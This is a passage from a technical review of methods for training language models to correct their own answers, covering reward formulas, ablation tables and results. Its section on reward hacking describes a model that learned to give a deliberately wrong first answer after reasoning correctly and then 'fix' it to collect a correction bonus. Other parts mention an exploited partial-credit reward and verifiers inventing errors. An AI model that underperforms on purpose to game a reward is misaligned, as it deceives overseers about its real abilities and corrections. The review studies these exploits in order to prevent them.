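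These are the largest gains from any of the methods here, but they mostly reflect correction with outside feedback, since the agent often learns that something is wrong from an error message or a user's objection. The restart also undoes the effects of the mistaken turn. The examples may therefore teach the model to respond well to a failed tool call more than to repair its own mistake afterwards. The full method also includes reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the examples alone.

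### Why repair is harder to teach than restraint

Written examples can easily teach a model the format of self-correction, because the format is the same every time. Ding and colleagues use a short supervised cold start to teach the format, then use reinforcement learning to teach the skill of correcting. Examples can also easily teach a model to leave correct answers alone. Pair-SFT with correct-to-correct examples kept every correct answer intact but did not lead the model to fix any wrong ones.

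How to correct an answer depends on the particular mistake and on the problem, which the model has just failed to solve. Written examples can make a model more likely to attempt corrections, but they don't supply the knowledge it lacks for new problems.

That may also explain why Tsui got much better results from fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Tsui planted errors in problems that the model could often solve, so a habit of checking was enough to fix many of them. Kang and colleagues measured natural errors, and even their dataset without corrections already contained a lot of checking, so adding corrections couldn't teach the model a new habit.

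## Can rewards be designed to favour correction?

When only the final answer earns a reward, a model can do well by answering correctly the first time and changing nothing. Several groups have therefore tried rewarding a model more for improving an answer than for repeating it. This has worked in some experiments but backfired in others, where a bonus for corrections can let a model increase its reward by making a mistake first and then fixing it.

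### Training in two stages

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), a two-turn method that many later ones build on. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the two answers, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The first stage of training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_2 - \beta_2\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_1)\big)\right]$$

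where x₁ is the problem, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the base model. Only the second answer earns a reward. The KL penalty, with weight β₂, keeps the first answer close to what the base model would have written. The model therefore can't get far by improving its first answer and repeating it, so it has to make the second answer better than the first.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this looks wasteful, since a better first answer would make the second one easier. They do it to prevent behaviour collapse, which would leave the second stage with few changed answers to reward.

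The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1) - \beta_1 \sum_{i=1}^{2} D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_i)\big)\right]$$

Here x₂ contains the problem, the first answer and the request to review. The bonus is α if the answer changes from wrong to right, −α if it changes from right to wrong, and zero otherwise. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, so the reward for the second answer is 11 if it corrects a mistake, 1 if it stays right, and −10 if it changes from right to wrong.

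The KL penalty is much weaker in this stage, so the first answer can improve. Its weight is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for maths and 0.25 for programming in the first stage. In some runs, Kumar and colleagues also supplied fixed first answers from the base model, which gave the model a wider range of answers to revise than its own improved attempts would have.

### How much SCoRe improved correction

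Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on maths problems and Gemini 1.0 Pro on programming problems.

| Test and model | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Wrong-to-correct | Correct-to-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, base model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, base model | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

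On the 500 MATH problems, the trained model corrected 29 wrong answers and made 7 correct answers wrong. If the two kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 10,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the gain.

On MATH, reviewing its answers lost the model 11.2 points before training and gained it 4.4 points afterwards, which gives the paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. The 1.2 points slightly understate the improvement in repair, because the trained model had fewer wrong answers to work on. It repaired 14.5% of them, compared with 9.7% for the base model.

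The base model's second answer is also a weak baseline, because reviewing lowers that model's accuracy and there would be no reason to ask for it. SCoRe's final answers are 11.8 points more accurate than the base model's first answers. Of that gain, 7.4 points come from better first answers and 4.4 from the review.

The programming results are better evidence of repair. The share of problems repaired almost doubled, which accounts for 7.3 points of the 9.2-point increase in the gain from reviewing. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these figures correspond to 25 repairs and 5 losses. In one repair, the model had to count the even and odd digits of a number. Its first program went through the number character by character and would fail on a minus sign. The second took the absolute value first.

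SCoRe's advantage was specific to the model's own mistakes. It repaired 60.6% of the faulty programs written by PaLM 2, barely more than Pair-SFT's 59.8%. But SCoRe gained 12.2 points from reviewing its own programs, whereas Pair-SFT lost accuracy. One would expect this benefit from on-policy training.

Kumar and colleagues trained the model to review its answer only once, but also tested it over ten attempts on MATH. Its accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off. The base model's accuracy never rose above that of its first attempt.

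### Removing parts of the method

Kumar and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SCoRe one at a time and tested each version on MATH to see which parts mattered.

| Version | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR instead of reinforcement learning in the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
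| Trained on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

Removing either the first stage or the bonus cut the gain from reviewing roughly in half. Reviewing still helped, so either part alone seems to give some protection against behaviour collapse. The evidence for each part is weaker than for the whole method, because the versions differ by only 9 to 15 problems in second-attempt accuracy and the paper gives a single result for each.

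The model in the last row, which was trained only to answer once, got 61.8% right. SCoRe's final accuracy is just 2.6 points higher, even though it writes two answers. A later section covers whether a second answer is a good use of the extra computation.

### Rewarding reflection within one response

Wan, Dou and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to vision-language models in *SRPO*, using the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Each response contains a first solution, a written reflection and a second solution.

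Training begins with a cold start on 10,000 examples. The model being trained writes the first solution, and o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, writes the reflection with access to the correct answer. About 70% of the first solutions are wrong. The reflection explains what to fix in these and suggests how to make the reasoning clearer or shorter in the rest. The supervised loss covers the entire response, so the model also learns to imitate its own wrong first solutions.

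Reinforcement learning with GRPO follows. The reward has five parts:

- 0.5 for putting the reasoning in the required format.
- 0.5 if the first solution is right.
- 0.25 for marking the reflection correctly.
- An "effectiveness" reward of 0.5 if the reflection turns a wrong answer into a right one, 0.25 if it keeps a right answer, 0 if it leaves a wrong answer wrong, and −0.25 if it spoils a right answer.
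- Up to 0.1 for a suitable length. The reward peaks when the whole response is twice as long as the first solution, and falls smoothly on either side. This discourages the model from padding its reflections.

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.4 over five tests before training, 49.8 after ordinary GRPO and 53.5 after SRPO. SRPO reached 51.3 with only 5,000 problems for reinforcement learning, while the GRPO run used 37,000.

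Part of SRPO's advantage over GRPO comes from o4-mini's reflections, which the GRPO model was not trained on. Without the cold start, SRPO's average fell to 51.2. Without the effectiveness reward, it fell to 52.0, so that reward accounts for 1.5 points of the 3.7-point advantage. A version of GRPO that had the model think twice without reflecting in between scored 50.3.

These scores measure final accuracy, and Wan and colleagues don't compare it with the accuracy of the first solutions in the same responses, so we can't tell whether the model got better at correcting itself. The reward includes half a point for a correct first solution, so first solutions probably improved too.

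Ding and colleagues couldn't reproduce SRPO's advantage over GRPO when they trained a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, with both methods. Averaged over seven tests, SRPO scored 67.4 and GRPO 68.0 with 8 rollouts per problem. With 16 rollouts, SRPO scored 68.3 and GRPO 69.1. This may not be a faithful test of SRPO, because the reward table they attribute to it differs substantially from the original.

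### When a wrong first answer earns more

In the table below, the SRPO column shows the sum of the parts of the original reward that depend on whether the answers are right. The next column shows the reward that Ding and colleagues tested. The last column shows the sum of SCoRe's second-stage rewards for both answers, with α = 10.

| First answer, second answer | SRPO | Tested by Ding and colleagues | SCoRe, both answers added |
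|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 0.50 | 1.00 | 11 |
| Right, wrong | 0.25 | −0.25 | −9 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Formula | 0.25r₁ + 0.5r₂ | −0.25r₁ + r₂ | −9r₁ + 11r₂ |

The formulas reproduce every entry in their columns. A right first answer raises the reward by a quarter of a point under SRPO and lowers it by the same amount under the reward that Ding and colleagues tested. The difference arises because SRPO gives its half point for accuracy to the first answer. Moving that half point to the second answer produces exactly the table that Ding and colleagues used.

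Suppose a model has an answer that is correct with probability p. Under this reward, its expected score is 0.75p if it gives that answer twice, but p if it first gives a deliberately wrong answer and then switches. The deliberate mistake therefore raises the expected score by a third, however confident the model is.

GRPO and GSPO strengthen this incentive because they divide by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. Suppose all eight rollouts on an easy problem end with the right answer, but one starts with a wrong answer. That rollout earns 1.00 and the others earn 0.75, which gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. With a plain final-answer reward, all eight would earn the same reward and the group would have no effect on the model. The shaped reward strongly reinforces the initial mistake along with its correction, and discourages the seven responses that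 were right from the start.

This exploit appeared when Ding and colleagues applied the shaped reward to single-pass correction, starting from their cold-start model. After about 200 steps, the model began to give a wrong first answer despite reasoning correctly, and then make a trivial correction. Training became unstable, and the model's overall reasoning eventually got worse.

In one example, a line AC has length 25, and the ratio of AB to AC is 2:5. The model calculates that AB is 10, checks this against the ratio and writes that the correct option is "(B) 10", but then gives D as its first answer. After the marker for reconsideration, it repeats the calculation, answers B and receives the full reward of 1.

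A response like this counts as a wrong-to-correct change, so a high repair rate can be a sign of reward hacking. In the extreme case, a model that could solve every problem would score 0% on its first answers and 100% on its second, without having corrected any real mistakes. Anyone using a correction bonus therefore has to check that it hasn't made first answers worse.

### Why SCoRe's larger bonus was safer

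By the same arithmetic, SCoRe should be much easier to exploit. If one reward covered the whole attempt, a model that knew the answer would earn 2 by giving it twice and 1 + α by starting with a wrong one, which comes to 11 when α is 10. A deliberate mistake would earn more whenever α is greater than 1, and Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1.

What prevents this is how SCoRe assigns credit. In reinforcement learning over several turns, a discount factor γ sets how much an earlier action benefits from later rewards. Under SCoRe's second-stage reward, the first answer's credit is

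$$r_1 + \gamma\,\big[r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)\big] = (1 - \gamma\alpha)\,r_1 + \gamma(1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

According to the paper's appendix, Kumar and colleagues used only the immediate reward for each answer, which is equivalent to γ = 0. The first answer's credit is then just r₁, which is 1 if the answer is right and includes none of the bonus for correcting a wrong answer on the second attempt. The model therefore gains nothing by making a mistake on purpose.

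Under the same formula, a right first answer starts to count against the model when γα is greater than 1. Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, which gives γα = 0.8, and behaviour collapse still occurred. They don't report a run with γ = 0.8 and α = 10, where a right first answer would earn 7 points less credit than a wrong one if the second answer was right in both cases.

In the single-pass experiment by Ding and colleagues, all tokens in a response share one advantage, so the first answer gets credit for the later correction. This explains why a bonus of 0.25 points caused trouble there, while a bonus of 10 did not in SCoRe. Ding and colleagues later used the same shaped reward successfully by excluding the first answer from the update, as a later section describes.

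SCoRe's first-answer accuracy on MATH rose from 52.6% to 60.0% because the second stage directly rewards correct first answers. Practice on the second answer can also carry over to the first. The bonus did not appear to lower first-answer accuracy, which was also 60.0% in the version without it. On HumanEval, first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of only two problems.

Separate credit also makes the bonus equivalent, on average, to scaling up the reward for the second answer. The second answer's total reward, r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), equals (1 + α)r₂ − αr₁. Because r₁ is already fixed when the model writes its second answer, subtracting αr₁ adds noise to individual updates but doesn't change their average direction. With α = 10, the average effect is the same as multiplying r₂ by 11.

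On average, the bonus gives as much weight to keeping a right answer as to fixing a wrong one, because a right second answer earns 11 points more than a wrong one whether the first answer was right or wrong. Kumar and colleagues instead describe the bonus as emphasising changes between right and wrong. Its effect is to make the second answer matter much more than the first, and more than the KL penalty. A useful control would be to drop the bonus and multiply r₂ by 11. If the results were the same, the method wouldn't need a reward for progress.

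### Other ways to limit the exploit

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports the same problem in training where a model answers, faces a challenge to its answer and then gives a final one. The reward favours correcting a flawed first answer, and the researchers had seen their training setup produce deliberately worse first answers. They therefore checked first-answer accuracy in their reported runs. It didn't fall, but it also rose in the version without the reward, so they treat this as a safety check and not as evidence that the reward works.

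They also checked how often the model adopted the challenger's answer. It did so 69.3% of the time without the reward and 39% to 42% with it. Finally, they looked for answers in an invalid format, which could also set up an easy correction. These stayed below 2% except in a comparison run using SCoRe on Gemma-2 9B, where about 5% of first answers were malformed. That could be a mild form of the exploit or an effect of training a different model.

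*COBALT* (2026), a method for writing programs over several turns, gives a bonus when a new program passes more tests than earlier ones. The earlier programs come from stored attempts included in the prompt, so the model can't make them worse to earn a larger bonus. But in preliminary experiments, where the main reward was the share of tests passed, the model exploited the reward by repeatedly producing partly correct programs. The final version gives 1 for passing every test, 0.2 for passing at least half, 0 for passing fewer and −0.1 for passing none, so a program that is almost right earns much less than one that works.

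### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Another approach is to reward the model for judging its answers accurately. The model can then earn as much reward for recognising a right answer as for recognising a wrong one, so it doesn't need to make a mistake to be rewarded.

*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models to alternate between solving a problem and checking the solution. The model tries again if it judges the solution wrong and stops if it judges it right. It therefore decides explicitly whether to revise, whereas SCoRe always prompts the model for a second answer.

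The cold start used between 3,111 and 4,614 examples per model. Each example contains up to three wrong attempts by the same model, each followed by a check that identifies it as wrong, and ends with a correct solution. Examples for harder problems contain more attempts. Ma and colleagues trained the model on the checks and the final solution but not on the wrong attempts.

They also found that the type of check matters. Models usually check an answer by solving the problem again, which tends to lead back to the same answer. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B checked its first answers this way, it recognised 91.2% of the right ones but only 56.7% of the wrong ones. When it had to check them without solving the problem again, it recognised 82.8% of the right ones and 68.0% of the wrong ones. Ma and colleagues chose the second method for the cold start, accepting more false alarms to catch more errors.

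They then compared two rewards. One scores only the last solution, giving +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The other scores every step, giving +1 to each solution that is right and each check whose verdict is accurate, and −1 otherwise.

Credit assignment matters here too. A right solution followed by an accurate check earns 1 + 1 = 2. A wrong solution that the model detects and corrects earns −1 + 1 + 1 + 1, which is also 2. If every step shared the total, training would not favour getting the answer right the first time. Ma and colleagues instead give each step its own reward and compare it with the rewards of other steps that follow the same sequence of successes and failures. A wrong first attempt is therefore penalised even if the model corrects it later.

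The table shows average accuracy on seven maths tests.

| Model | Before training | After cold start | Reward for every step | Reward for last solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 36.7% | 38.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 35.3% | 42.4% | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.6% | 59.3% | 62.0% | 62.4% |

Most of the improvement in the two Qwen models came from the cold start. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 81.6% at that stage, then reached 83.4% with a reward for every step or 84.4% with a reward for the last solution. The first gain is weak evidence of learned correction, because the model started as a base model that hadn't learned to follow instructions, and training it on the same number of long solutions from another reasoning model raised it to 80.2%. The publisher's instruction-trained version scores 83.2%.

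Scoring every step improved the accuracy of the checks more than rewarding only the last solution did, but it didn't lead to better final answers overall. Rewarding only the last solution did more to help the models catch wrong answers. With either reward, models corrected wrong first answers more often and changed right ones to wrong ones less often.

A plain final-answer reward improved correction here but failed in the single-pass experiment by Ding and colleagues. The cold start probably explains much of the difference. Here it taught the models to check each solution and try again after finding a fault, so their rollouts should have contained far more repairs to reward. Ding and colleagues' cold start taught the model to write a second answer but not to decide whether it needed one. The experiments also differ in their models and tasks, so a direct test would have to apply both cold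 starts to the same model.

### Judging proofs without an answer key

Self-assessment matters more when a program can't check the final answer, as with mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that a model asked to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The model could improve a proof when someone else pointed out the problems.

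Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier. Mathematicians scored proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The verifier's reward was higher the closer its score came to the mathematicians' score. But it could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right low score while inventing errors that weren't there. The researchers therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. When they added its feedback to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

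The model that writes the proofs learns from both checks. It produces a proof and a self-assessment, and its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m\big)$$

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's own score, and m is the quality of its written assessment. R_format checks that the response has the required format.

If the format and the written assessment are perfect, a complete proof that the model rates as complete earns a reward of 1. A fundamentally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model rates it as flawed and nothing if the model rates it as complete. A proof with minor gaps earns 0.62 if the model rates it honestly and at most 0.50 if the model rates it as complete. An honest rating always increases the reward, but never enough for a bad proof to earn more than a good one, so the model does best by finding and fixing problems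 before it submits the proof.

However, the reward doesn't encourage the model to express its uncertainty. Suppose the model assigns a proof a 60% chance of being complete and a 40% chance of being fundamentally flawed. Scoring it 1 gives an expected accuracy of 0.6, while scoring it 0.5 gives 0.5. The model therefore does best by scoring the proof as complete, even when it is quite uncertain.

Shao and colleagues tested correction on 31 problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist. The model wrote a proof and assessed it, then received its own output and tried to fix the problems it had found. It stopped when it gave itself a perfect score or had made eight attempts. The average score rose substantially with more permitted attempts. When the model used its own scores to choose the best of 32 final proofs, the chosen proofs were also much better than average,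 so its self-assessments were informative about proof quality.

The final verifier graded these proofs, and the model had learned to write proofs that this kind of verifier would accept, so some of the improvement could come from errors that the verifier misses. Human experts graded a separate set of results, which were also strong. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof.

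The competition results came from a much larger search. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 assessments of each, then refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. This is still intrinsic self-correction, because the same model wrote and checked the proofs without an answer key, but it takes far more computation than a single review. The results show that a model trained this way can find and fix faults in its own proofs. Shao and colleagues don't report a run without the self-assessment part of the reward, so it's unclear how much of that ability comes from rewarding honest self-assessment and how much from first training the same model as a verifier.

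## Can rollouts be altered to contain more corrections?

A bonus can't reward corrections that the model never writes, so several groups have changed the rollouts themselves. They replay the most useful ones, make the model continue after it has finished, join parts of different responses, or start the model partway through a mistake. Some of these changes make corrections far more common in training, but they can also make the training text less like what the model would write on its own.

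### Replaying useful rollouts

When Wang and colleagues trained VL-Rethinker in 2025, they first dealt with vanishing advantages. Their method, selective sample replay, removes every rollout with an advantage of zero from the training batch and fills the gaps with stored rollouts from earlier batches. It draws stored rollout j with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{|\hat{A}_j|^{\alpha}}{\sum_k |\hat{A}_k|^{\alpha}}$$

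where α sets how strongly the draw favours large advantages. Rollouts whose result was unusual for their group therefore come back most often. With α = 1, the model would see a lone right or wrong answer from a group of eight again 2.65 times as often as an answer from an evenly split group.

Stored rollouts go out of date as the model changes. Wang and colleagues limit this by emptying the store after every 1,024 questions, when they also update the copy of the model that generates rollouts. Replayed rollouts therefore come from the same version of the model as the rest of the batch.

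Keeping rollouts for longer is riskier. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, stored them for up to ten training steps while training text models of three sizes on maths. When they kept every fresh rollout and added half as many old ones, average accuracy over five tests was 0.6 points above GRPO for the two smaller models and 1.66 points above it for the largest (4 billion parameters). The 1.66-point gain is uncertain, because repeated runs of this method had a standard deviation of 2.25 points. When they instead drew the whole batch from a single pool of old and new rollouts, the largest model scored 0.8 to 1.8 points below GRPO. *ExGRPO* (2025) stores only rollouts from problems that the model solves some of the time, and groups them by success rate.

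The table shows how each part of VL-Rethinker's training affected the 7-billion-parameter model. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Training | MathVision | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU-Pro | EMMA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.0 | 70.9 | 51.4 | 38.8 | 26.2 | 42.7 |
| Zero-advantage rollouts removed | 28.5 | 72.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 | 26.9 | 43.5 |
| Selective replay | 29.8 | 72.4 | 53.2 | 40.9 | 29.5 | 45.2 |
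| Forced rethinking | 32.3 | 74.9 | 54.2 | 41.7 | 29.7 | 46.6 |

### Forcing the model to rethink

Replay reuses what the model has already written, so it can't add missing corrections. Wang and colleagues therefore added forced rethinking, in which a program appends "Wait, does it seem right?", "Wait, there might be a mistake" or "Wait, let's double check" to a fraction of the finished rollouts, and the model continues from there. For each question, the program keeps up to two continued responses that end with the right answer, and a supervised loss trains the model to imitate them. They also prompt the model to check its reasoning regularly.

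This filter keeps every response that ends with the right answer, including those that only confirm a right first answer. Suppose the model gets 70 of 100 first answers right, and rethinking repairs three answers and spoils three. Seventy responses then end with the right answer, but 67 of them only confirm the first answer. Supervised training on these 70 responses would mostly teach the model to recheck its answers, since only three show it correcting a mistake.

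Training with forced rethinking raised the average by 1.4 points. To test whether the model needed this training, Wang and colleagues made a version without it rethink every answer at test time. Its accuracy on MathVision, a set of maths questions with images, rose by about 0.7 percentage points (2.49% of its original value), compared with about 2.5 points (8.46%) for the version with the training. The version without the training sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones when it rethought them. The trained version rethought some answers without a trigger, and how often it did so varied considerably between tests.

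The comparison gives only final accuracy, so it doesn't show that the trained model repaired more mistakes. The model's extra stage of training may also have improved its first answers.

### Joining halves of different responses

When a group of rollouts includes a wrong response and a right one, a program can place the right answer after the wrong one to form a correction, even if no single response contains a correction. Ding and colleagues used this idea to build Octopus, short for "correction-specific rollouts". They released it in February 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, under the title *Where Signals Are Sparse, We Synthesize*.

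For each problem, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes eight responses, each with a first answer, the correction marker and a second answer.
2. A program joins every first answer to every second answer, which gives 64 combinations, including the eight original responses.
3. The program keeps the eight originals, so the model never trains only on spliced text.
4. It adds eight of the new combinations, chosen so that half of the 16 responses end right and half end wrong. For the right endings, it takes wrong-to-correct pairs first and falls back on correct-to-correct pairs if it runs out. For the wrong endings, it draws at random from the correct-to-wrong and wrong-to-wrong pairs.

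Suppose both answers are right in five of the eight responses and wrong in the other three. None of the responses contains a correction, but pairing each of the three wrong first answers with each of the five right second answers gives 15 wrong-to-correct combinations.

| First answer, second answer | Original responses | All combinations | Training group | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
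| Right, right | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.75 | +0.78 |
| Wrong, right | 0 | 15 | 3 | 1.00 | +1.28 |
| Wrong, wrong | 3 | 9 | 4 | 0 | −0.72 |
| Right, wrong | 0 | 15 | 4 | −0.25 | −1.22 |
| Total | 8 | 64 | 16 | | |

Five original rollouts already end with a correct answer, so the program adds three repairs to make eight. The other five additions must end with a wrong answer. The program draws them from 21 new combinations, of which 15 go from correct to wrong and six from wrong to wrong. The table is based on an assumed draw of four correct-to-wrong combinations and one wrong-to-wrong, which is close to the average.

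The table uses the shaped reward that led to deliberate mistakes in whole-response training. This reward is safer here because the first stage of training leaves the first answer out of the update. The full reward gives a tenth of its weight to format, but this doesn't affect the advantages if all 16 responses have the right format.

Without the additions, the five right responses would each have an advantage of +0.77 and the three wrong ones −1.29. Training on these responses would discourage the model from repeating a wrong answer, but none would contain a wrong answer followed by a right one.

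The additions increase the number of examples but add no new solutions. If only one of the eight responses is right, all seven repairs must use its second answer. That answer then appears eight times in the training group, once after its own first answer and once after each of the seven wrong ones.

The second half of a spliced repair also isn't a response to the mistake before it, because the model wrote it after a different first answer. Pair-SFT has the same limitation. But Octopus should have less distribution shift, because it makes new pairs from the current model's answers, and it also shows the model second answers that fail.

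### Teaching the format first

Splicing works only if each answer makes sense on its own. When Ding and colleagues prompted the model for a second answer, it often continued the first one or revised part of it. A second answer that says "the third step should give 24" makes no sense when spliced after a different solution.

They therefore began with a supervised cold start on 10,000 examples, in which both answers are complete solutions. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the model they were training, wrote the first answers. They compared two versions of the second answers, one written by the same model and the other by a larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct. The larger model saw the question, the correct answer and the first answer, and was instructed to write a complete solution without mentioning the earlier one.

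Training on the model's own second answers sharply lowered its entropy, and the model then improved less during reinforcement learning. With the larger model's answers, entropy stayed close to that of a plain GSPO run from the original model, and rewards rose higher than in either of the other two runs.

A likely reason is that training a model on text it already finds probable makes it even more confident in that text. Training it on another model's text makes it more likely to use wordings and methods it would otherwise seldom choose. Octopus depends on this variety, because if all eight rollouts reach the same answer, it can't combine a wrong answer with a right one. But the larger model also saw the correct answers, so its solutions were probably better. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping entropy high.

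The cold start alone raised average accuracy over seven tests only slightly, from 62.2 to 63.4, while the full method reached 71.7.

Ding and colleagues also tried letting any answer fill either position, so that a first answer could appear after the marker and a second answer before it, but training collapsed. They attribute the collapse to a difference in distribution between first and second answers. The cold start probably contributes to this difference, because it teaches the model to write first answers in its own style and second answers in the larger model's style.

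### Which pairs help most

To test the augmentation, Ding and colleagues trained one model without it and another with random combinations. The average score was 67.4 with only the eight original responses. Adding eight random combinations raised it to 68.6, and adding selected ones instead raised it to 71.7. They conclude that the gain comes from more examples of effective self-correction and not just from a larger group.

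However, random combinations also contain repairs. Suppose k of the eight responses are right both times and the rest are wrong both times. Selection adds 8 − k repairs, while eight random additions contain k(8 − k)/7 on average. With selection, exactly half of the 16 responses end right, compared with an average of 2k with random additions.

| Right responses among the original 8 | Repairs, selected | Repairs, random | Right endings out of 16, selected | Right endings out of 16, random |
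|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.0 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.1 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.1 | 8 | 10 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.0 | 8 | 14 |

On problems that the model nearly always solves, selection mainly adds responses with wrong final answers, and it adds no more corrections than chance would. Some of the 3.1 points may therefore come from balancing correct and wrong final answers. To separate this effect from that of the added corrections, researchers could keep the balance but use correct-to-correct pairs for the responses that end correctly.

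Reusing answers takes less time than generating the same number of new ones. A training step took 958 seconds with Octopus and 1,323 seconds with GSPO on 16 fresh rollouts. GSPO on eight rollouts took 753 seconds per step, less than Octopus mostly because Octopus updates the model on 16 responses.

### What splicing can't provide

A group needs at least one right answer and one wrong answer to produce a repair, so splicing fails on the same groups that have vanishing advantages. The table applies the earlier formula, 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, to groups of eight in which each response is either right both times or wrong both times. The last column shows the average number of repairs the selection rule adds per group, including groups where it can't add any.

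| Success rate (p) | All 8 wrong | All 8 right | Right and wrong answers | Average repairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 57.0% | 3.8 |
| 25% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 5.2 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% | 4.0 |
| 75% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0.8 |
| 99% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 7.7% | 0.1 |

Even on problems that the model solves 90% of the time, splicing produces an average of 0.8 repairs per group of eight rollouts. This is about 30 times the 0.024 repairs expected at the natural rate of 0.3%.

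But if all eight responses are wrong, no combination ends with a right answer, so the program fills the group at random and the model learns nothing about correctness from it. Octopus can therefore train a model to make a better second attempt at problems it sometimes solves, but not to solve problems it always fails.

Spliced responses are also off-policy, since the model might never have written that second answer after that first one. Ding and colleagues use GSPO to cope with this, and compute its importance ratio only for the second answer, given the first answer in the spliced response. The ratio therefore corrects for changes in the model since it generated the rollouts, but not for the change of first answer. At the first update, the ratio equals 1 even if the model would almost never have written the second answer after this first one. Complete second answers should limit the problem,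 since they depend more on the question than on the first answer.

### Several revisions of one answer

Another approach is to sample several second answers to the same first answer, which keeps the whole response on-policy. *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to write Python code that reproduces a chart. A program runs the model's code and returns either the resulting image or an error message, so the model corrects itself with outside feedback.

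In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model writes one version of the code and then eight revisions of it, and only the revisions are used to update the model. All eight start from the same code, so their advantages depend only on the quality of the revisions. The model also wrote each revision in response to that code, unlike the second half of a splice. Tang and colleagues found that the model's first versions improved during this stage too, although the update excluded them. A second stage trains the first version and the revision together.

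Even when all eight revisions start from the same first answer, none may improve on it. If the reward only marked answers right or wrong, the revisions would often all succeed or all fail, and the group would give no training signal. Chart code avoids much of this problem because its reward is a graded score for similarity to the original chart, so revisions rarely tie and even a small improvement counts.

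Tang and colleagues also show that feedback can make a model look better at correction than it is. With feedback but without this training, Qwen3-VL-8B raised its score by 1.5% on the second turn, mainly because it fixed crashes, for which it had an error message, and 10.7% more of its programs ran. Among charts whose code ran both times, its score fell by 1.03%. MM-ReCoder did improve charts whose code already ran.

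### Starting inside a mistake

When a model almost always solves a problem, its rollouts contain few wrong answers to correct. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, collected these rare failures and made the model continue from partway through them.

They sampled 128 responses to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems from a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. For 2,147 of the problems, 121 to 127 of the responses were correct. For each of these problems, they took one wrong response and cut it at nine different points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They kept the cut from which the model reached the correct answer closest to half the time. Reinforcement learning started from that cut, with the beginning of the wrong response used only as context.

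Average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same problems reached only 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty reached 44.0%. Cutting every wrong response at its midpoint worked almost as well, at 44.3%, and didn't require testing each cut.

Kim and colleagues then tested recovery directly on 131 problems that each of their models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each model continued from the first 30% of one of its own responses.

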